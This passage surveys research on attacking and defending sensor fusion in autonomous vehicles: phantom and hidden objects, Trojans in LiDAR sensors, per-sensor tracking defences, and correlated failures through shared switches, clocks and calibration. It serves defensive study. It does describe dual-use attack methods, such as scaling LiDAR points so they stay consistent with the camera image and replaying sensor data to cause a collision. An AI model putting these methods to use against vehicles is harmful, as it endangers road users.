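Cao and colleagues thought that radar might make their attack harder but doubted that it would prevent it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) then attacked LiDAR, camera and radar together in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. On a real vehicle testbed, two small objects were enough to hide a target vehicle, so adding a third type of sensor does not guarantee protection against this attack.

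Hardening the networks helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the cone attack's success rate from 100% to 66%, and retraining the camera network on altered benches reduced the bench attack's to 69%. Cao and colleagues also suggested adding cameras and LiDARs with different viewpoints, but did not test this.

A hidden cone still blocks laser pulses, so its surface is in the LiDAR data even when the network fails to recognise it. A simpler program could look for anything solid above the road without trying to identify it. This check would be much harder to defeat by reshaping the cone, but it might also make the car brake for spray or a drifting plastic bag. It wouldn't help with the mannequin, which is solid.

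### Matching false signals

An attacker could also try to make several sensors detect an object that isn't there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, proposed projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting matching returns into the LiDAR. They simulated the effect without building the equipment, by editing recorded data before the software combined the two sensors' data.

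Khan and Hasan used recordings from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and copied cars and pedestrians from some scenes into others, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. Each false object consisted of an image patch and a cluster of LiDAR points in the matching place. The software used the sensors' calibration, which describes their relative position and orientation, to match each LiDAR point to part of the image. It attached the image information to the point and passed the result to a detection network called PointPillars.

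The network detected 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. Khan and Hasan counted an attack as successful when the network detected the right type of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

This is weak evidence about attacks on sensor fusion. The experiment used only one fusion system. It also included no test with just one sensor's data falsified, so we can't tell whether the image patches made any difference. The false LiDAR points were copies of real objects, which a good detector should recognise, so the 85.5% may mostly measure how well PointPillars finds ordinary cars and pedestrians.

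The result also doesn't show that an attacker could produce the same data from the roadside. Both false signals would have to arrive within the same processing cycle, typically within tens of milliseconds, and line up according to a calibration the attacker can only estimate. The LiDAR in the recordings takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. The attacker would have to keep adjusting both signals as the car moved, and strong sunlight could weaken the infrared pattern. Khan and Hasan leave a physical test to future work.

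*SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, found that few studied sensor fusion and that real-world testing was limited. It also describes a simulation of the same combined attack, but Khan and Hasan co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

Some attackers may not need to coordinate signals. Learned fusion models often combine the sensors' data before identifying objects, so they produce no separate result from the unattacked sensor that could contradict the false one. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid cars from one such model in simulation by adding LiDAR points above them, without changing the images. The success rate was 39% with 20 points and 99% with 200. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on camera-LiDAR models through the camera alone.

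### A compromised sensor

An attacker whose code runs inside a sensor doesn't need a line of sight or a well-timed laser. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who plants a Trojan, meaning hidden malicious hardware or software, in one sensor, perhaps through a supplier or a software update. Encryption doesn't help, because the Trojan can change the readings before they are encrypted.

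This attacker sees only the compromised sensor's data. They can't access the driving computer, don't know what software it runs, and may not know where the sensor is on the car. To pass basic integrity checks, they must preserve the structure and timing of the data packets. A LiDAR Trojan can therefore change the distance measured in each direction, but not the directions themselves.

Falsified LiDAR data was enough to mislead the Apollo driving system in a simulator, even though Apollo also used a camera. In one test, a false object made the car brake hard. In another, the attacker replayed recent LiDAR data in reverse order, and the car hit a stopped vehicle.

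A camera can miss such changes because an ordinary image shows an object's direction but not directly its distance. In a simple camera model with focal length $f$, a point at $(X,Y,Z)$ appears in the image at

$$(u,v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z},\; \frac{fY}{Z}\right).$$

Multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same positive number doesn't change $u$ and $v$, so an attacker can move a real car's LiDAR points towards the sensor while keeping them lined up with the car in the image. The match is only approximate because the LiDAR and camera are not in exactly the same place. Like a hidden attack on a power grid, this attack makes a change that doesn't show up in the other measurements.

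Hallyburton and colleagues proposed two defences, one of which changes how the software decides whether a tracked object is real. Tracking software usually keeps a score for each object, raising the score when a sensor detects the object and lowering it when a sensor misses the object. If a sensor should detect the object with probability $P_D$, a miss changes the score by $\log(1-P_D)$, or about $-2.3$ when $P_D$ is 0.9.

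Suppose a false car adds 3 to the score through the LiDAR in every frame, while the camera detects nothing and subtracts 2.3. The combined score still rises by 0.7 per frame, so the software eventually accepts the false car as real. The proposed monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects an object when the scores differ too much. Here the gap grows by 5.3 per frame, so the monitor soon rejects the false car.

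The monitor is less useful when the attacker shifts a real car's points, because the camera still detects a car in that direction. The other defence therefore also estimates distance from the camera image. It tracks objects separately with each sensor and compares their positions in three dimensions.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the defences on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, another public dataset. The table shows the share of scenes in which an attack on the LiDAR made the car wrongly perceive danger. Each cell gives the KITTI result, then the nuScenes result.

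| Attack | Ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion | With the monitor | With separate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object added | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Recent data replayed in reverse | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Real object's points shifted | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |

Separate tracking did much better than the monitor. According to the paper's introduction, the monitor cut the success rate of false-object attacks to below 20%, and separate tracking cut dangerous incidents to below 5% for every attack, but neither did quite that well.

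The table also leaves out the danger of missing a real object, which both defences increased. When an attacker removed an object's LiDAR points in the KITTI scenes, ordinary fusion missed 0.06 more objects per frame than it did without the attack. With the monitor the increase was 0.42, and with separate tracking it was 0.43. Both defences delete an object when the sensors disagree about it, so they have the same weakness as a rule that requires two LiDARs to agree.

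Hallyburton and colleagues concluded that attacks on the camera alone matter little, because the fusion systems they studied rely on LiDAR for an object's position. In one system, random errors of 100 pixels in the camera detections barely affected tracking, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR detections made it much worse. But random errors are a milder test than a designed attack, and *Fusion is Not Enough* shows that some models can be attacked through the camera. The conclusion may hold only for systems that give the camera a minor role.

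The attacker in Cao and colleagues' study could not reach the driving computer. An attacker with access to it could bypass the sensors by writing a false list of objects or sending brake commands directly, and no sensor layout would prevent this. A separate emergency brake with its own sensor and computer might still stop the car, much as an independent float switch can stop a pump. But it would be an imperfect backup, since Cao and colleagues cite a 2019 report that emergency brakes in popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time.

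### Sensors that fail together

A designer may count three sensors as three obstacles for an attacker. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of compromising each one, and success with one has no effect on the others. The probability of losing all three is then

$$0.1^3 = 0.001.$$

Now suppose all three sensors send their data through one network switch, which the attacker can compromise with probability 0.05. Whoever controls the switch controls all three readings. If $c$ is the probability of losing the switch and $p$ the probability of losing each sensor, the total is

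$$c + (1-c)p^3 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051.$$

The shared switch makes a complete loss about 51 times as likely. Adding a fourth sensor to the same switch would reduce the probability of a complete loss only from 0.051 to 0.050, while halving the risk to the switch would reduce it to about 0.026. These probabilities are invented, and a designer will rarely know the real ones, but the calculation shows why adding sensors helps little when they share a weak component.

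If the system accepts any reading that two of the three sensors agree on, the attacker needs to compromise only two. The probability that at least two are compromised is 0.028 without the shared switch and about 0.077 with it.

Identical sensors can fail together even without a shared switch. Once an attacker has found a flaw in one LiDAR, exploiting that flaw in two more of the same model may take little extra work. If the chance of compromising each further sensor rises from 0.1 to 0.8 after the first success, the probability of losing all three is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.064$. A shared supplier creates a similar risk, because one malicious update could reach every sensor. Buying from different suppliers helps only if their products don't contain the same vulnerable chip or software.

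An error in a shared clock can make all the sensors wrong while their readings still agree. Suppose a LiDAR and a camera share a clock that is 50 milliseconds out of step with the car's navigation system. At 30 metres per second, the car would place every stationary obstacle 1.5 metres from its true position on the map, and comparing the two sensors would not reveal the error. Phasor measurement units at different substations have a similar weakness when they rely on satellite time.

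Calibration is another shared component. The system that Khan and Hasan tested relied on it to match LiDAR points with the image. If an attacker changed the stored angle between the two sensors by one degree, points from a pedestrian 20 metres away would appear about 35 cm to one side. The software might then treat the pedestrian as two unrelated objects and reject both, even though the attacker had not tampered with either sensor.

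### What extra sensors cost

Some sensors are expensive. Hallyburton and colleagues give prices of more than $30,000 for a LiDAR with 32 lasers and more than $75,000 for one with 64. Adding two more of the cheaper model would therefore add over $60,000 to the cost of a car. These prices are for particular Velodyne models and may not reflect those of newer ones. The owner also has to pay for wiring, power and the computing to process the extra data.

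Maintenance costs rise too. Lenses get dirty, mountings move and readings drift. Readings from a badly maintained sensor differ from the others in much the same way as readings from a compromised one, so someone has to find the cause.

Adding sensors also adds comparisons, and each comparison can raise a false alarm. A system that compares every pair of its $N$ sensors makes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 3 for three sensors and 45 for ten. If each comparison causes one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a system with three sensors has one about every 333 hours, and a system with ten has one about every 22 hours. The designer can make fewer comparisons or require several sensors to disagree before raising an alarm, but the system may then miss more attacks.

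Every new sensor is also a possible entry point. If each sensor has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is 27% with three sensors and 65% with ten. One is enough if the car brakes for anything that any sensor reports, or if the attacker can use the sensor to break into the rest of the car's network. A designer can reduce the second risk with a connection that lets the sensor send readings but receive nothing. The manufacturer could not then fix a flaw in the sensor remotely, so a mechanic would have to update each one by hand.
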